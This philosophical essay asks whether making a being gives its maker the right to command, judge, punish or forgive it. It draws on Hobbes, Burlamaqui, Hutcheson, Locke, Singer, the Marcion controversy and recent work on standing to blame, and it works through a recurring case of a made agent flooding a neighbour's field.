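Hobbes defines "punishment" as affliction for sin, so God can punish only sinners. But Hobbes thinks God also has the right to afflict people who haven't sinned, and that this right comes from his power alone. He finds this distinction in the book of Job where, on his reading, God agrees that Job is innocent and justifies Job's suffering by pointing to his own power. Hobbes adds that God could justly have made Adam suffer even if Adam had never sinned, just as he makes animals suffer, though they can't sin.

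Hobbes's argument from power, like al-Ghazali's from ownership, gives God a right to do as he likes with the innocent and the guilty alike. Hobbes is more open about this, calling it a right of afflicting. For affliction to count as punishment, the sufferer must have broken a law, and power alone doesn't establish one.

Hobbes thinks ruling takes more than power. God has power over animals, plants and stones, but Hobbes says calling this a kingdom is only a metaphor, because a king rules by commands, promises and threats, which stones can't understand. A ruler must also publish his laws clearly enough that nobody can plead ignorance. Hobbes denies that atheists are God's subjects. They don't recognise any command as God's, so he counts them as God's enemies, along with people who believe in God but think he takes no interest in what anyone does.

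God has the same power over an atheist as over a monk. If he may hold the monk to account for breaking his laws but may only fight the atheist, as an army may shoot at enemy soldiers but can't try them for disobeying its own officers, then something other than power must explain the difference.

Hobbes also describes God's natural punishments, which don't seem to require anyone to have a right. He says they are the bad consequences of what people do, such as disease from overindulgence, accidents from rashness, and rebellions against princes who govern carelessly. But a man with a hangover hasn't answered to anybody for his drinking. If God arranged the world so that drinkers would suffer, we can still ask what gave him the right to do so. Otherwise, the hangover is just bad luck that the man could have avoided.

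### Hobbes on parents

Hobbes also denies that begetting children gives parents power over them. Franklin-Hall explains that Hobbes derived parental power from the child's consent to submit to somebody who could otherwise destroy it. In an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes compares a man who becomes sovereign over his children in this way to a conqueror who spares his enemies on condition that they obey him.

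Hobbes thinks a mother rules her newborn first because it is in her power, and anyone who rules her rules the child too. If she abandons it and a stranger finds and feeds it, he thinks the stranger rules it instead. Locke also gives the foster parent authority, but limits it to what the child needs. For Hobbes, a parent's power has no natural limit, and the child becomes free only if the parent releases it.

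An infant can't consent to anything. Franklin-Hall suggests that Hobbes may have thought small children obey as trained animals do, without having any duty to obey. As they begin to understand what a duty is, their habit of obeying becomes a kind of tacit consent.

Hobbes thought that a promise could bind someone who would have died if he hadn't made it. Most people doubt this, but a promise is at least the kind of thing that can create a duty, and in God's natural kingdom nobody has promised God anything. Hobbes allows that ancient Israel had a covenant with God, but he treats that as a separate kingdom. So he has a better explanation of why a child must obey its mother than of why most people must obey God.

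### The irresistible bully

Hadsell argues that being able to punish people gives God no more authority than a bully has over the schoolchildren whose lunch money he takes. Hobbes could object that the children might tell a teacher or outgrow the bully, whereas nobody can escape God. But if the bully were stronger than every teacher and lived for ever, the children would have a much better reason to pay, and they would still be paying only to avoid a beating. Hobbes does say that people have a duty to worship God, but he takes the rules of worship from the way weak people honour strong ones, in hope of a benefit, for fear of harm or in thanks for past favours.

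Pufendorf made a similar point about strength. If the only reason a man can give others to obey him is that he is stronger, they may decide to obey for a while, but they can do as they please once they stop being afraid. This argument applies to human bullies, but it is hard to extend to a being whom people will always have reason to fear.

The Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui has a test that avoids this problem. In *Of the foundation of sovereignty, or the right of commanding*, a chapter of his eighteenth-century work on natural law, he says that people have a duty to obey someone only if they would think it wrong to resist him even if they could. This test applies even to a being whom nobody will ever be able to resist. A child who found a way to keep his money from the immortal bully would do nothing wrong, so he has no duty to obey the bully.

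Burlamaqui says that if a powerful being is malicious, the first reasonable response is to resist him and, if possible, destroy him. When resistance is hopeless, people may submit to avoid something worse, but their submission is forced, and they may break free as soon as they can. Burlamaqui thinks they can't have both a right to resist and a duty to obey.

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz objected that if power made people just, they would be just in proportion to their strength, which they aren't. This objection is a greater problem for the Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that every individual has a right to do whatever it has the power to do, than for Hobbes. Hobbes can answer that he bases God's right on power that nobody can resist, which no human being has. But if a robber gets no authority over his victim by being twice as strong, it is hard to see how he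 would get it by being infinitely strong. Hobbes can reply only that an irresistible robber would have no reason to give up his natural right, but that right was merely a liberty.

### Strength and just reasons

Pufendorf thought a superior needs both strength and "just reasons" for limiting someone's freedom. A superior has such reasons if he has done the other person some great good, clearly means him well, can look after him better than he can look after himself, and claims the right to direct him. He also has them if the other person has agreed to obey. Pufendorf thought people would fear and respect a superior who had both strength and just reasons. He didn't think the reasons were enough without strength, because people could ignore a weak superior and suffer nothing for it.

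Leibniz thought this account was circular. Pufendorf said that duties come from the commands of a superior, but also that nobody is a superior without just reasons. This doesn't explain what makes those reasons just before anyone with authority has commanded anything. The easiest way to avoid the circle is to accept that some things are just before anyone commands them. Leibniz did accept this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he thought justice is founded on reason and not on the will of any superior, even God. If he was right, the agent at the sluice had a duty to leave the neighbour's field alone whether or not it had a superior.

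Jean Barbeyrac, the French jurist who translated Pufendorf and defended him against Leibniz, thought that God's authority over people was justified because he made them. In notes on Grotius that Liberty Fund quotes, he grants that people can work out what is reasonable and fitting from the nature of things. But he thinks they have a duty to act on it only if they have a supreme master, who can only be their creator.

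Barbeyrac argued that an artist is master of his work. He wrote that if a sculptor could make living statues, this alone would entitle him to demand obedience from the marble he had shaped and given understanding. Barbeyrac thought God has an even better claim, because God also made the material. This might show that God has a better claim than the sculptor to own the statue, but one could still raise Layman's objection and ask why the statue has to obey its owner.

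### The malicious creator and the good rescuer

Burlamaqui thinks Barbeyrac's argument rests on power again. A creature can't resist its creator, who could annihilate it at any moment, but this doesn't show that it ought to obey. Burlamaqui asks us to imagine a creator who made people only to make them unhappy. He would still be their creator and could still force them to do things, but they would have no duty to obey him. Burlamaqui concludes that creating someone isn't enough to give the creator a right to command them. He suspects that Barbeyrac silently assumes the creator is also wise and good.

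The example shows that malice can take away a creator's right, but not that creating people contributes nothing to it. A doctor who poisons her patients should lose her licence, but she still got it by passing her exams. To find out whether creating people matters, we also need to consider a good ruler who created nobody.

In *The origin of our ideas of virtue or moral good*, first published in 1725, Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher who taught in Glasgow, imagines that our creator is malicious and that a good being rescues us and has the power to govern us better. Hutcheson thinks the rescuer would have a perfectly good right to govern. He also imagines two equally wise and good beings, only one of whom made us. He thinks we would have a stronger obligation to obey our maker, because we would also owe him gratitude.

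So Hutcheson uses creation as a tie-breaker. It would rarely matter, because two perfectly wise and good beings would agree about everything important. Neither would tell the agent to flood the field, for example. But if one told it to chop wood and the other told it to fetch water, it should chop wood if the first had made it.

Hutcheson also explains why he doesn't base God's right to govern people on ownership. He thinks people need property rights because they wouldn't work hard if others could take what they produced. An infinitely wise and good God would never use his authority against the general good, so Hutcheson sees no reason why God must own people to govern them. This makes sense if rights exist to promote the general good, as Hutcheson believes. Someone who thinks people have a right to run their own lives, even when others could run them better, will need another argument.

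Rescuing people also doesn't clearly give the rescuer a right to rule them. If an army frees a town from bandits, the townspeople may be very grateful and still want an election. Hutcheson agrees when the rescuer is human. He allows that a bold legislator might free an oppressed people without asking them first, and hand their affairs to a council they elect. But he says that no human's superior wisdom or goodness gives him a right to make laws for others without their consent.

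Hutcheson distinguishes God from human rulers, who he says cannot prove their wisdom and goodness well enough to make their subjects feel secure. God is all-knowing and benevolent, and has none of the needs that usually lead rulers to harm people. But if lack of proof were the only obstacle, a woman who proved that she was wiser and kinder than her brother could tell him whom to marry. Most people would think she should advise him and let him decide.

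Another difficulty is proving that God is good. Hutcheson says that God's goodness is highly probable, because nature seems designed for the good of the whole, but that we may have no conclusive argument for it. Some people will find that reassuring enough, though Job had seen much evidence against God's goodness.

### Putting the three together

Burlamaqui concludes that the right to command comes from superior power together with wisdom and goodness. He thinks that none of these is enough alone:

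- If a being were far more excellent than I am but took no interest in me, I would be as free as if he didn't exist.
- Somebody who wishes me well isn't my master because of it. Even if he has done me a favour, I owe him gratitude and not obedience.
- A powerful being who wants to hurt me is an enemy.

Burlamaqui thinks nobody could reasonably object to obeying a being who knew what would make people happy, wanted them to be happy and had the power to bring it about. Obedience would be the surest and shortest way to happiness. Anyone who disobeyed and suffered for it would have to admit it was his own fault.

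Even if power, wisdom and goodness each fail to give a maker the right to judge, they might do so together. But in Burlamaqui's account, wisdom and goodness make it sensible to obey and power makes it dangerous not to, and both facts are about what will happen to the person who obeys or disobeys. A patient who stops taking his tablets and gets worse has been foolish, and may admit that it was his own fault, but he hasn't wronged the doctor.

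Burlamaqui also disagrees with Barbeyrac about force. Barbeyrac thought that force only helps a superior exercise a right he already has, whereas Burlamaqui thought it was part of what gives the superior that right. Burlamaqui asks what use it would be to be a sovereign if you couldn't make anyone obey. Perhaps it wouldn't be much use, but someone can have a right without being able to enforce it. If a boxer borrows fifty pounds from a frail old man and refuses to pay it back, he still owes the money even if the old man can't make him pay.

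### The argument from perfection

The philosophers David Baggett and Jerry Walls have a more recent argument that relies on all of God's perfections at once. As Hadsell reports it, they say that because God is perfect, there are no good grounds for doubting his authority, and that without a rational basis for rejecting it, people ought to accept it. People refuse to obey human rulers because the rulers may be ignorant, corrupt or cruel, but God could have none of these faults.

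Hadsell points out that the conclusion could mean two things. The first is that God has authority over people because he is perfect. This follows only if authority is one of his perfections or his perfections guarantee it, and Hadsell doubts both. God would presumably have been just as perfect if he had never made anyone, and then he would have had authority over nobody. A defender could reply that a perfect being would necessarily have authority over anyone who existed, but that is what the argument was supposed to prove.

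The conclusion might instead mean that people have good reasons to put themselves under God's authority, and would be unreasonable not to. Hadsell thinks this follows, but it doesn't show that they are already under it. His comparison with the personal trainer, taken from Stephen Darwall, applies here too. If the trainer stops a woman in the park and orders her to do twenty press-ups, the exercise might do her good, but she may walk on without explaining herself. If she had signed up for his classes, his instructions would have authority, but only about exercise and only in the gym.

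A trainer needs authority to give a client a new duty, but not to point out one she already has. One could object that morality, unlike fitness, isn't optional, so if the trainer sees her kicking a dog and tells her to stop, she can't reply that she never signed up. But she already had a duty to stop, and a six-year-old could have told her so.

A better argument for Baggett and Walls's conclusion might appeal to God's honesty. A perfectly wise and honest being would know whether he had authority and wouldn't claim it if he didn't. So if God says he has authority over people, he has it. This argument seems valid, but it shows only that God has authority, not why he has it. If a scrupulously honest woman says she owns a house, that is excellent evidence that she does, but she owns it because she bought it, not because she is honest.

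### When people need someone in charge

Knowledge does sometimes seem to give a person authority over people who never agreed to it. Suppose a ship sinks, and one passenger in the lifeboat is an experienced sailor. If she tells the people on the left to stop rowing, they ought to stop, even if they don't know why. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a general theory that fits this case. He argued that a person normally has authority over others if they would do better at what they already have reason to do by following her directions than by deciding for themselves.

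The trainer is a problem for this theory, because the woman in the park might do better by following his directions too. But the passengers in the lifeboat depend on each other. Each owes it to the rest to help get everyone ashore, and they can't do that if everybody rows as he thinks best. A passenger who ignores the sailor mostly wrongs the other passengers. God could have authority of this kind if people owed each other something they could achieve only under his direction. But the sailor didn't build the boat, and her authority would be the same if she had.

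Her authority is also limited to some kinds of judging. If a passenger starts steering towards the rocks out of spite, she may order the others to take the oar away from him. But her skill at sailing gives her no right to decide his punishment once they are safely on the beach.

### Good judges and rightful judges

Suppose the wisest retired judge in the country is on holiday in the village when the agent opens the sluice. She questions the witnesses carefully and works out what happened, whether the agent had an excuse and how much the crop was worth. Everyone would be sensible to believe her. But she is now a private citizen, so she can't sentence the agent.

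The maker's wisdom makes her better at assessing what the agent did, but anyone may assess that. Her goodness makes her less likely to be cruel or exaggerate the offence. It may also protect her standing to blame the agent, which a hypocrite might lack, but she could still lack standing if the offence is not her business.

These qualities can also help choose between people who already have a right. If Locke is correct that anyone may punish a wrongdoer where there is no government, the villagers would have good reason to leave it to the retired judge rather than a bad-tempered neighbour. The same reason would favour God over any human being, since nobody would judge more accurately or fairly. But it would favour him equally if somebody else had made the wrongdoer, and it would favour the judge over a stupid or vindictive maker.

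The neighbour whose field the agent flooded may not be powerful, wise or good. She might be foolish, spiteful and too ill to get out of bed. It would be unwise to let her judge the agent or decide on a punishment, but the agent still owes her for the crop.

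## Repairing harm without having made the wrongdoer

The neighbour's field is still flooding while the village argues about who may judge the agent. The stranger knows how to close the gate, and hardly anyone would tell them to get the maker's permission first. If the maker is away or refuses to help, the stranger may close it. So perhaps a maker who repairs a harm may also do so simply because he is able to, rather than because he made the agent.

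The argument for this goes roughly as follows. It is a reconstruction, pieced together from Locke and from modern writers on rescue and aid:

1. When someone suffers a harm, anyone who can repair it at a bearable cost, without wronging anybody, has a reason to repair it and may do so.
2. Having made the wrongdoer adds nothing to this permission.
3. So a stranger who can repair the harm may do so if the maker can't or won't.
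4. A maker who repairs the harm has the same permission as the stranger.
5. So a maker's right to repair harm rests on his capacity.

Repair covers stopping a harm, undoing it and compensating the victim. It doesn't include blaming or punishing whoever did it.

The sluice case shows that a person can have permission to close the gate without having made the agent who opened it. This doesn't prove the second premise, because the maker might also have a separate permission that comes from having made the agent, just as a woman may run into a burning house both because a child is inside and because the house is hers. We can test for this second permission by removing the first. Suppose the neighbour wants her field flooded so she can grow rice, and tells everybody to leave the gate alone. The stranger and the maker must now both leave it alone, since having made the agent doesn't entitle the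 maker to overrule the neighbour about her own field.

### The child in the pond

The best-known defence of something like the first premise is the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. By his figures, keeping them alive for a year would cost £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Singer argued that people who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. In his example, someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even though it will muddy their clothes.

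Singer doesn't mention how the child got into the pond. If an older boy pushed him, the passer-by still ought to go in, even if they have never met the boy's parents. Singer also denies that anyone's duty is smaller because others could help. If several people are standing round the pond doing nothing, each still ought to help. So the maker being nearer doesn't excuse the stranger at the sluice from helping.

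The first premise is only that repair is permissible. Many people think Singer asks too much of them, but even those who consider giving money to refugees merely generous think it is permissible.

The exception that matters more here is that his principle doesn't require people to do anything wrong in itself. Someone who believes in makers' rights could therefore accept the whole principle and add that interfering with a creature without its maker's permission is wrong in itself.

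The pond gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose it belongs to a farmer who has put up a sign telling everyone to keep out. The passer-by should ignore the sign and save the child. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who held that material goods exist to meet human needs and that property must not prevent them from doing so. If a maker's right over his creature resembles ownership, it should give way as the farmer's does. A defender could say that a maker's right is much stronger than a farmer's, but it would have to be strong enough to forbid the rescue of a drowning child.

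Singer concedes that people may be better able to judge what nearby victims of a disaster need, and that this would be a reason to help those victims first. Similarly, whoever made the agent may know what calms it down, which would be a good reason to send for the maker. But a nurse who had looked after the agent for years might know just as well, and a maker who had not seen it since making it might know nothing useful.

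### What Locke lets a stranger do

Locke gives a more general reason why strangers may step in. In section 6 of the *Second Treatise of Government*, he says people ought to preserve the rest of mankind when their own survival isn't at stake. He bases everyone's right to punish on this duty, since anyone who may protect mankind may restrain a person who threatens it. The victim's right to reparation comes from her right to preserve herself, which helps explain why only she can waive it.

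In section 8, Locke says that only reparation and restraint can justify harming an offender. He counts deterring the offender and other people as part of restraint. On this view, punishment is a way of preventing harm, so it isn't surprising that Locke lets strangers punish. Someone who thinks wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when their suffering prevents nothing can't use his argument. The stranger may take the handle off the gate so that the agent can't open it again, but it's harder to settle whether they may also make the agent suffer for having opened it.

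Locke's biblical evidence also causes him trouble. After murdering his brother, Cain says that anyone who finds him will kill him. Locke takes this to show that even Cain knew that everyone had a right to punish him. But Cain might fear being killed without thinking that his killers would be in the right. And in the next verse of Genesis, which Locke doesn't mention, God threatens sevenfold vengeance on anyone who kills Cain and puts a mark on him to protect him. Here the maker forbids strangers to punish. A defender of Locke could say that God was making an exception, which he would hardly need to do if nobody had the right to punish Cain.

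Reparation is more limited because the claim belongs to the victim. The stranger may close the gate without asking, because there is no time and the neighbour would almost certainly agree. They may replant the field unless she objects, and collect money for her from the agent unless she would rather release it from the debt. So the first premise is most secure when repair means stopping a harm, since compensating the victim requires her agreement. The maker has no say in either case. If the neighbour wants her money, he can't cancel the debt by forgiving the agent.

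### The god who rescued other people's creatures

In the second century, Christians argued about a case like the stranger's. Marcion, a Christian from Pontus on the Black Sea, taught that there are two gods. Irenaeus reports in *Against Heresies* that Marcion called the god of the Jewish scriptures the author of evils, said he delighted in war, and held that Jesus came from a father above that god. This higher god had made none of the people he came to save.

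Marcion's followers were proud that their god had helped people he had not made. In *Against Marcion* (translated at New Advent), the North African writer Tertullian reports their claim that "one work is sufficient for our god", namely that he had set human beings free. They thought this was the best kind of goodness because he showed it to strangers to whom he owed nothing.

Irenaeus, bishop of Lyon, objected that the people weren't this god's to rescue. In Book IV, he asks how a god can be good if he draws people away from their maker, and adds that such a god is unjust to the maker, whose possessions he takes. In Book V, he says that Christ came righteously because he came to his own handiwork and didn't snatch somebody else's property. Tertullian compares Marcion's god to a man who takes another man's slave, claims him for someone else and turns him against his master's life, and says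 he almost called such a deliverer a kidnapper.

Tertullian expects his readers to side with the master. To make the offence sound worse, he adds that the slave is still living in his master's house, eating his food and trembling under his whip. Hardly anyone today would want to send the slave back. If anything, the example now supports Marcion, because it seems obvious that a stranger may help a man escape from someone who whips him.

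Tertullian makes a better comparison in passing, when he says that Marcion's god takes a son from his father. Someone who lures a happy boy away from good parents is a kidnapper, however kindly he treats the boy afterwards, because the parents were looking after him. But if a neighbour sees the father holding the boy's head under water, she may pull the boy out. Likewise, if the Creator treats people badly, as Marcion thought, they need rescuing from him even though he made them. Tertullian denied that the Creator treats people badly, and if he was right, a stranger has no harm to repair.

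Tertullian also complains that Marcion's god came too late. People had been suffering and dying since Adam, and this supposedly better god had done nothing about it. Tertullian says that whoever can prevent something is responsible if it happens. He compares the god to a doctor who holds back a remedy so that the cure will be more expensive and more famous.

This complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge of kidnapping. If Marcion's god was wrong not to rescue people earlier, he must have been free to rescue them, even though he hadn't made them. Tertullian could answer that he is only showing what follows from Marcion's beliefs, and that he himself thinks this god had no right to intervene at all. But then he can't also blame the god for the delay. In any case, a late rescuer may still act. If the stranger watched the water rise for an hour, they deserve blame for waiting, but they should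 still close the gate.

Irenaeus has a stronger objection, about forgiveness. In the Gospels, Jesus forgives a paralysed man's sins, and Irenaeus argues in the same Book V that only the one people have sinned against can truly do this. If they had disobeyed one god and a different god forgave them, the second would be giving away something that wasn't his. That seems right. If the stranger closed the gate, turned to the agent and said "I forgive you", the neighbour could reply that forgiving the agent was up to her.

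But this rule gives the right to forgive to whoever suffered the wrong. Irenaeus's God can forgive people because they broke his commandment. Irenaeus also calls him their maker, but the argument would still work if somebody else had made them, as long as his commandment bound them. By the same rule, the neighbour also has something to forgive, even though she didn't make the wrongdoer.

In Book III of *Against Heresies*, Irenaeus argues that Marcion undermines both of his gods by having one judge people and the other save them. He says a judge must be good to be just or wise, and a saviour must test the people he helps to be good. He may be right about the judge, but a lifeboat crew doesn't ask whether drowning people deserve to live, and nobody thinks worse of the crew for it. Judging and saving can be separate jobs, just as a town can staff its court and its lifeboat with different people.

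Tertullian similarly complains that Marcion's god forbids sins but never punishes them, so he might as well have allowed them. This would be a serious fault in a ruler, but a rescuer doesn't have to forbid anything, so Marcion could have avoided the problem by having his god forbid nothing. Tertullian reports that when he asked what would become of sinners, the Marcionites said their god would cast them away and they would end up in the Creator's fire. If so, the rescuer would leave punishment to the maker, though the capacity argument doesn't explain why the maker should have a right to punish.

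### When being able is not enough

This time the reservoir is about to burst, and the owner of the wheat field below has agreed to lose her crop to save the village. The agent opens the sluice above her field. A man walking home, who knows none of this, sees the agent do it, knocks him down and closes the gate, and the village floods.

The man was strong enough to stop the agent, and he meant well. A defender of the capacity argument can say that he lacked capacity in the full sense, because he didn't know enough to do any good. That's true, but he didn't know that he lacked it. A rule that lets people act whenever they really can repair a harm is little help to someone who has ten seconds to decide. A better rule would let people act when they have good reason to believe they can, and make them answer for the damage if they were careless.

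Locke sees a similar danger in section 13, where he admits that people who judge their own cases will favour themselves and their friends and punish their enemies too harshly. He agrees that government is the cure, but he thinks an absolute monarch is worse than having no government, because nobody may question him. Where there is no government, anyone who judges wrongly is at least answerable to the rest of mankind. Locke is talking about human rulers, but his reason would also count against a human maker who claimed that nobody else could question how he treated what he had made.

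Once there is a government, people should normally leave punishment to it, but they needn't wait for a constable before closing a gate that is letting water into a field. This is partly because stopping the water is more urgent than holding a trial. It is also easier to see that a field is flooding than to find out who is guilty and how guilty they are.

Being able to repair a harm doesn't make every way of repairing it permissible either. The stranger could fully compensate the neighbour by giving her grain stolen from a rich man's barn, but that would wrong the rich man. Without the condition that a rescuer must not wrong anybody, the argument would start to look like Hobbes's, which gives a right to whoever has irresistible power.

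A different problem arises when several people can help. Suppose five people reach the sluice together and must close its three gates in the right order. If each runs to the nearest gate, they may make things worse. Singer discusses a similar problem with giving money to refugees. If everybody gives as much as they can at once, the refugees will receive more than they can use and some donors will have made pointless sacrifices. He replies that this happens only when people don't know what the others are doing, because those who give later can see how much the refugees still need. That works for a relief fund that stays open for months, but at the sluice somebody has to tell the others which gate to take. It should be whoever knows the gates, and the agent's maker may never have seen them.

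### Who has to do the repairing

With five people on the bank, each may also wait for the others to act. In *Distributing responsibilities* (2001), the political philosopher David Miller asks how to identify the person who has to act. He calls this person's special duty to put a bad situation right "remedial responsibility". Brooks quotes him as saying that it is morally intolerable to let suffering continue when someone could relieve it, so we must hold somebody responsible for relieving it.

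One rule Miller considers, the "capacity principle", assigns these responsibilities according to how well each person can carry them out. Under it, the best swimmer on the beach should go in after the drowning child.

But Miller has doubts about the principle, which Ballivian (2019) quotes and tries to answer in *The Capacity to Aid*. The best rescuer could be the one most likely to succeed or the one who would suffer least by trying, and these may be different people. The strongest swimmer might find the rescue very distressing, or hate the attention that rescuers get. If he is only slightly stronger than the next swimmer, it isn't obvious that he should go.

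Ballivian replies that a person's capacity to help has nothing to do with how burdensome helping would be. Fear reduces a swimmer's capacity if it might make him freeze in the water, but not if it would only make him miserable. He imagines two people who are equally likely to save the child, one in a swimsuit and the other in work clothes that the water would ruin. He thinks they have equally strong obligations.

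He may be right about what "capacity" means, and either of them would have to go into the water if the other weren't there. But if both are there, the one in the swimsuit should go. If she stayed on the sand and left it to the man in the suit, he could fairly complain. Miller wants to know how to choose between people who could all help, so he has good reason to consider how much of a burden helping would be for each of them.

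It also isn't always fair to choose the person who would suffer least by helping. If one man lives by the river and doesn't mind cold water, he would have to get up every time somebody fell in, while his neighbours slept. At some point, he and his neighbours ought to buy a boat and take turns doing the rescues.

The capacity principle also ignores how the harm came about. If an older boy pushed the child into the sea, a lifeguard who swims better than he does should rescue the child. But the boy should pay for the child's lost glasses, even if the lifeguard has more money. In *Distributing Responsibility*, Tadros (2020) says it is widely held that the fairness of making someone pay compensation varies with their responsibility for the harm.

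Miller came to combine capacity with other considerations. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), according to Dzah, he relies on six factors:

- causal responsibility
- moral responsibility
- outcome responsibility, which people can bear for the results of their choices even without being at fault
- capacity
- community
- benefit

Having made the wrongdoer could matter under several of these headings, though it isn't on the list itself. A maker who gave the agent its spiteful temper helped cause the flood. If he knew how spiteful it was and let it wander near a reservoir, he may also be morally responsible. And if he earns money by hiring it out, he benefits from it. The stranger has none of these connections to the flood. So having made the wrongdoer can help determine whether someone has to repair the harm, even if it doesn't determine whether he is allowed to.

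If a car company fits faulty brakes, it has to pay for new ones, but any competent mechanic may fit them. Being responsible for the repair doesn't entitle the company to stop the driver from going to a mechanic. Similarly, if the maker owes the neighbour a new crop, she can insist that he provide it, but he can't make her wait for him when the stranger is offering to replant the field that afternoon. He may ask to do the work himself, but she can say no.

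Unlike a set of brakes, the agent chose to do harm, so it should have the first duty to repair it. John Gardner explained why with his continuity thesis. In a passage that Psarras quotes, he says that when someone wrongs another person, the reasons the wrongdoer failed to act on "are still awaiting conformity". The agent had reasons not to ruin the crop. It can no longer do what they required, so it must do the best it still can, perhaps by replanting or paying. On Gardner's account, it owes this to the same person as before, the neighbour, and it owes the maker repair only if it also had a duty to the maker not to flood the field.

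The person who should act first therefore needn't be the one who pays. The stranger closes the gate because they are there. The agent should pay for the crop and for the stranger's boots. If it has no money, the neighbour may ask the maker to pay. The maker may owe a good deal if he gave the agent its temper and let it loose, but much less if he took every care.

### Whose question the agent has to answer

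The neighbour is ill in bed and can't close the gate. She may still blame the agent, tell it to stop and demand to know why it did this to her. So a person doesn't need to be able to repair a harm in order to blame the wrongdoer for it. If that ability were required, the worst-injured victims would have the least right to complain.

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You might get him to move by making him sympathise with you. He would then want your pain to stop, and anybody else who could stop it would have the same reason to do so. Or you might tell him to get off your foot. You would then be making a demand that you think you have the authority to make, and he would owe it to you to comply.

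The capacity argument depends on reasons of the first kind. The flood is bad, so whoever can stop it has a reason to. The argument therefore applies equally to floods that nobody caused. If a storm had opened the gate, the stranger would have had just as much reason to close it, but there would have been nobody to question. So the argument can't show that the agent owes anybody an explanation.

On Darwall's view, the stranger may still rebuke the agent as a fellow member of the moral community, even without knowing how to work the gate.

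The legal philosopher Antony Duff thinks that when we say someone is responsible for something, we should also ask to whom he must answer for it. A nurse who arrives at work drunk has to answer to her patients and the hospital. A man who hears about it on the bus may think badly of her, but she needn't explain herself to him. In *Answering for Crime* (2007), Duff argues that criminals normally answer to their fellow citizens, in whose name the court tries them. A court must therefore be able to explain what entitles it to call a defendant to account, and his guilt and the court's power to punish him are not enough.

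Locke would disagree, because he thinks that anyone who breaks the law of nature wrongs the whole human species. Duff would say this only of the gravest crimes, such as genocide. Locke's view seems too broad for many wrongs. If a man breaks a promise to take his sister to the seaside, people in another country have no claim to hear his reasons. But a foreigner who sees the agent flooding the field can surely ask it why, and "mind your own business" would be a poor reply. Perhaps anyone who shares a morality with the agent can ask that question, but only a political community that the agent belongs to, or has at least entered, can put it on trial.

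If the agent asks its maker why it should answer to him, he may be able to say that he is raising it, or that he lives in the village that has to deal with what it did. These are good answers, but a foster parent could give the first and any villager the second. If he made the agent and left, he can give neither answer, and explaining how the agent came to exist doesn't show why it owes him an account of the flood.

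A theist may say that God belongs to the moral community, or rules it. Tertullian calls the Creator "the Author, the Judge, the injured Head of our race". If God is the rightful head of the human race and people have wronged him, it makes sense for him to call them to account. But the same would be true of a rightful head who hadn't made them. If Marcion's god had persuaded people to join his kingdom and live by its laws, they would have had to answer to him for breaking those laws, even though he hadn't made any of the people.

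## When having made the wrongdoer counts against judging

Suppose the maker comes back to the village and tells the agent that it should be ashamed of flooding the field. The agent replies, "You made me like this." It might mean that it isn't responsible for the flood, in which case nobody should blame it. Or it might accept that it deserves blame but object to hearing it from its maker. If the second objection is sound, having made the agent gives the maker less right to judge it than the stranger has.

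### Two ways to silence a critic

Much of the recent discussion of standing started with G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006), which is about who may condemn terrorists. In passages that Todd quotes, Cohen distinguishes two versions of the retort "Who are you to condemn me?"

He calls one of them "look who's talking". Shapiro complains that Goldstein didn't come to the club last night, though everybody was expecting him. Goldstein points out that Shapiro stayed away twice last week. Unless Shapiro can explain why his own absences were different, he is in no position to criticize Goldstein's, even if Goldstein did let everyone down.

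Cohen calls the other retort "you're involved in it yourself". Suppose a Nazi officer orders a soldier to do something terrible and threatens to kill him if he refuses. Even if the soldier ought to refuse and die, Cohen thinks the officer can't condemn him for obeying, because the officer had a part in the deed. A critic can be involved in many other ways, such as asking for the deed, helping with it or selling the weapons used.

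Both retorts leave other critics free to speak. Members who go to the club every night may still grumble about Goldstein, and anyone who had no part in the soldier's crime may condemn him.

A wrongdoer can seldom object that its maker has done the same thing. If God blames a man for stealing a bicycle, Todd says, the man can hardly reply that God steals bicycles too. But he might reply that God gave him the means to steal it and did nothing to stop him.

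Cohen also seems to think that involvement can disqualify a critic who did nothing wrong. This matters in God's case because most theists think he never does wrong. If only wrongful involvement counted, they could defend God's right to blame people simply by showing that he is perfect.

### Diana and Ernie

*Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame* (King, 2015) quotes a case invented by the American philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a maker is about as involved as anyone could be. Diana, a goddess, creates a fertilised egg in a woman. She knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe, so she can work out everything the egg will lead to. She arranges its atoms to bring about a certain event thirty years later. The egg becomes Ernie, a man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, decides that a certain act would be best and does it,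 which brings about the event Diana wanted. In the version that matters here, he murders someone for selfish reasons.

Diana can make this calculation because her universe is deterministic, which means its state at any moment, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Compatibilists think people in a deterministic universe could be morally responsible for what they do if they meet conditions such as understanding what they are doing and responding to reasons. Incompatibilists think nobody in such a universe could be. They point out that Ernie meets all the conditions compatibilists usually set, yet it seems unfair to blame him for doing what Diana designed him to do.

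Many compatibilists reply that Ernie is still responsible. Cyr, in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, defends this reply by comparing two murderers with exactly the same character and life. Neuroscientists programmed one at birth, and the other got his character by chance. Neither man chose the character he started with, and both have equal control over what they do. So if the second man is responsible, the first is too. Cyr suggests that we may excuse the first man only because we are thinking about the neuroscientists, much as a soldier in a firing squad feels less responsible because other people are shooting.

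Incompatibilists can accept the comparison and conclude that neither man is responsible, so it doesn't settle the dispute. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing* (2012), Todd tried to get further by asking whether Diana may blame Ernie, rather than whether we may. Even someone who is happy to see Ernie convicted would probably be appalled if Diana turned up at the trial to denounce him.

Diana might be unfit to blame anyone simply because she is wicked, so Todd replaces her with a perfectly good God who writes the whole history of the world and then sets it going. King sets out the argument like this:

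1. If God determined everything people do, he couldn't blame them for their wrongs, even if they met all the compatibilists' conditions for responsibility.
2. The best explanation of this is that incompatibilism is true.
3. So incompatibilism is true.

If the argument works, the agent's answer to its maker is stronger than it seemed. An agent whose maker determined everything it did wouldn't be guilty of anything, so neither the maker nor the stranger could blame it.

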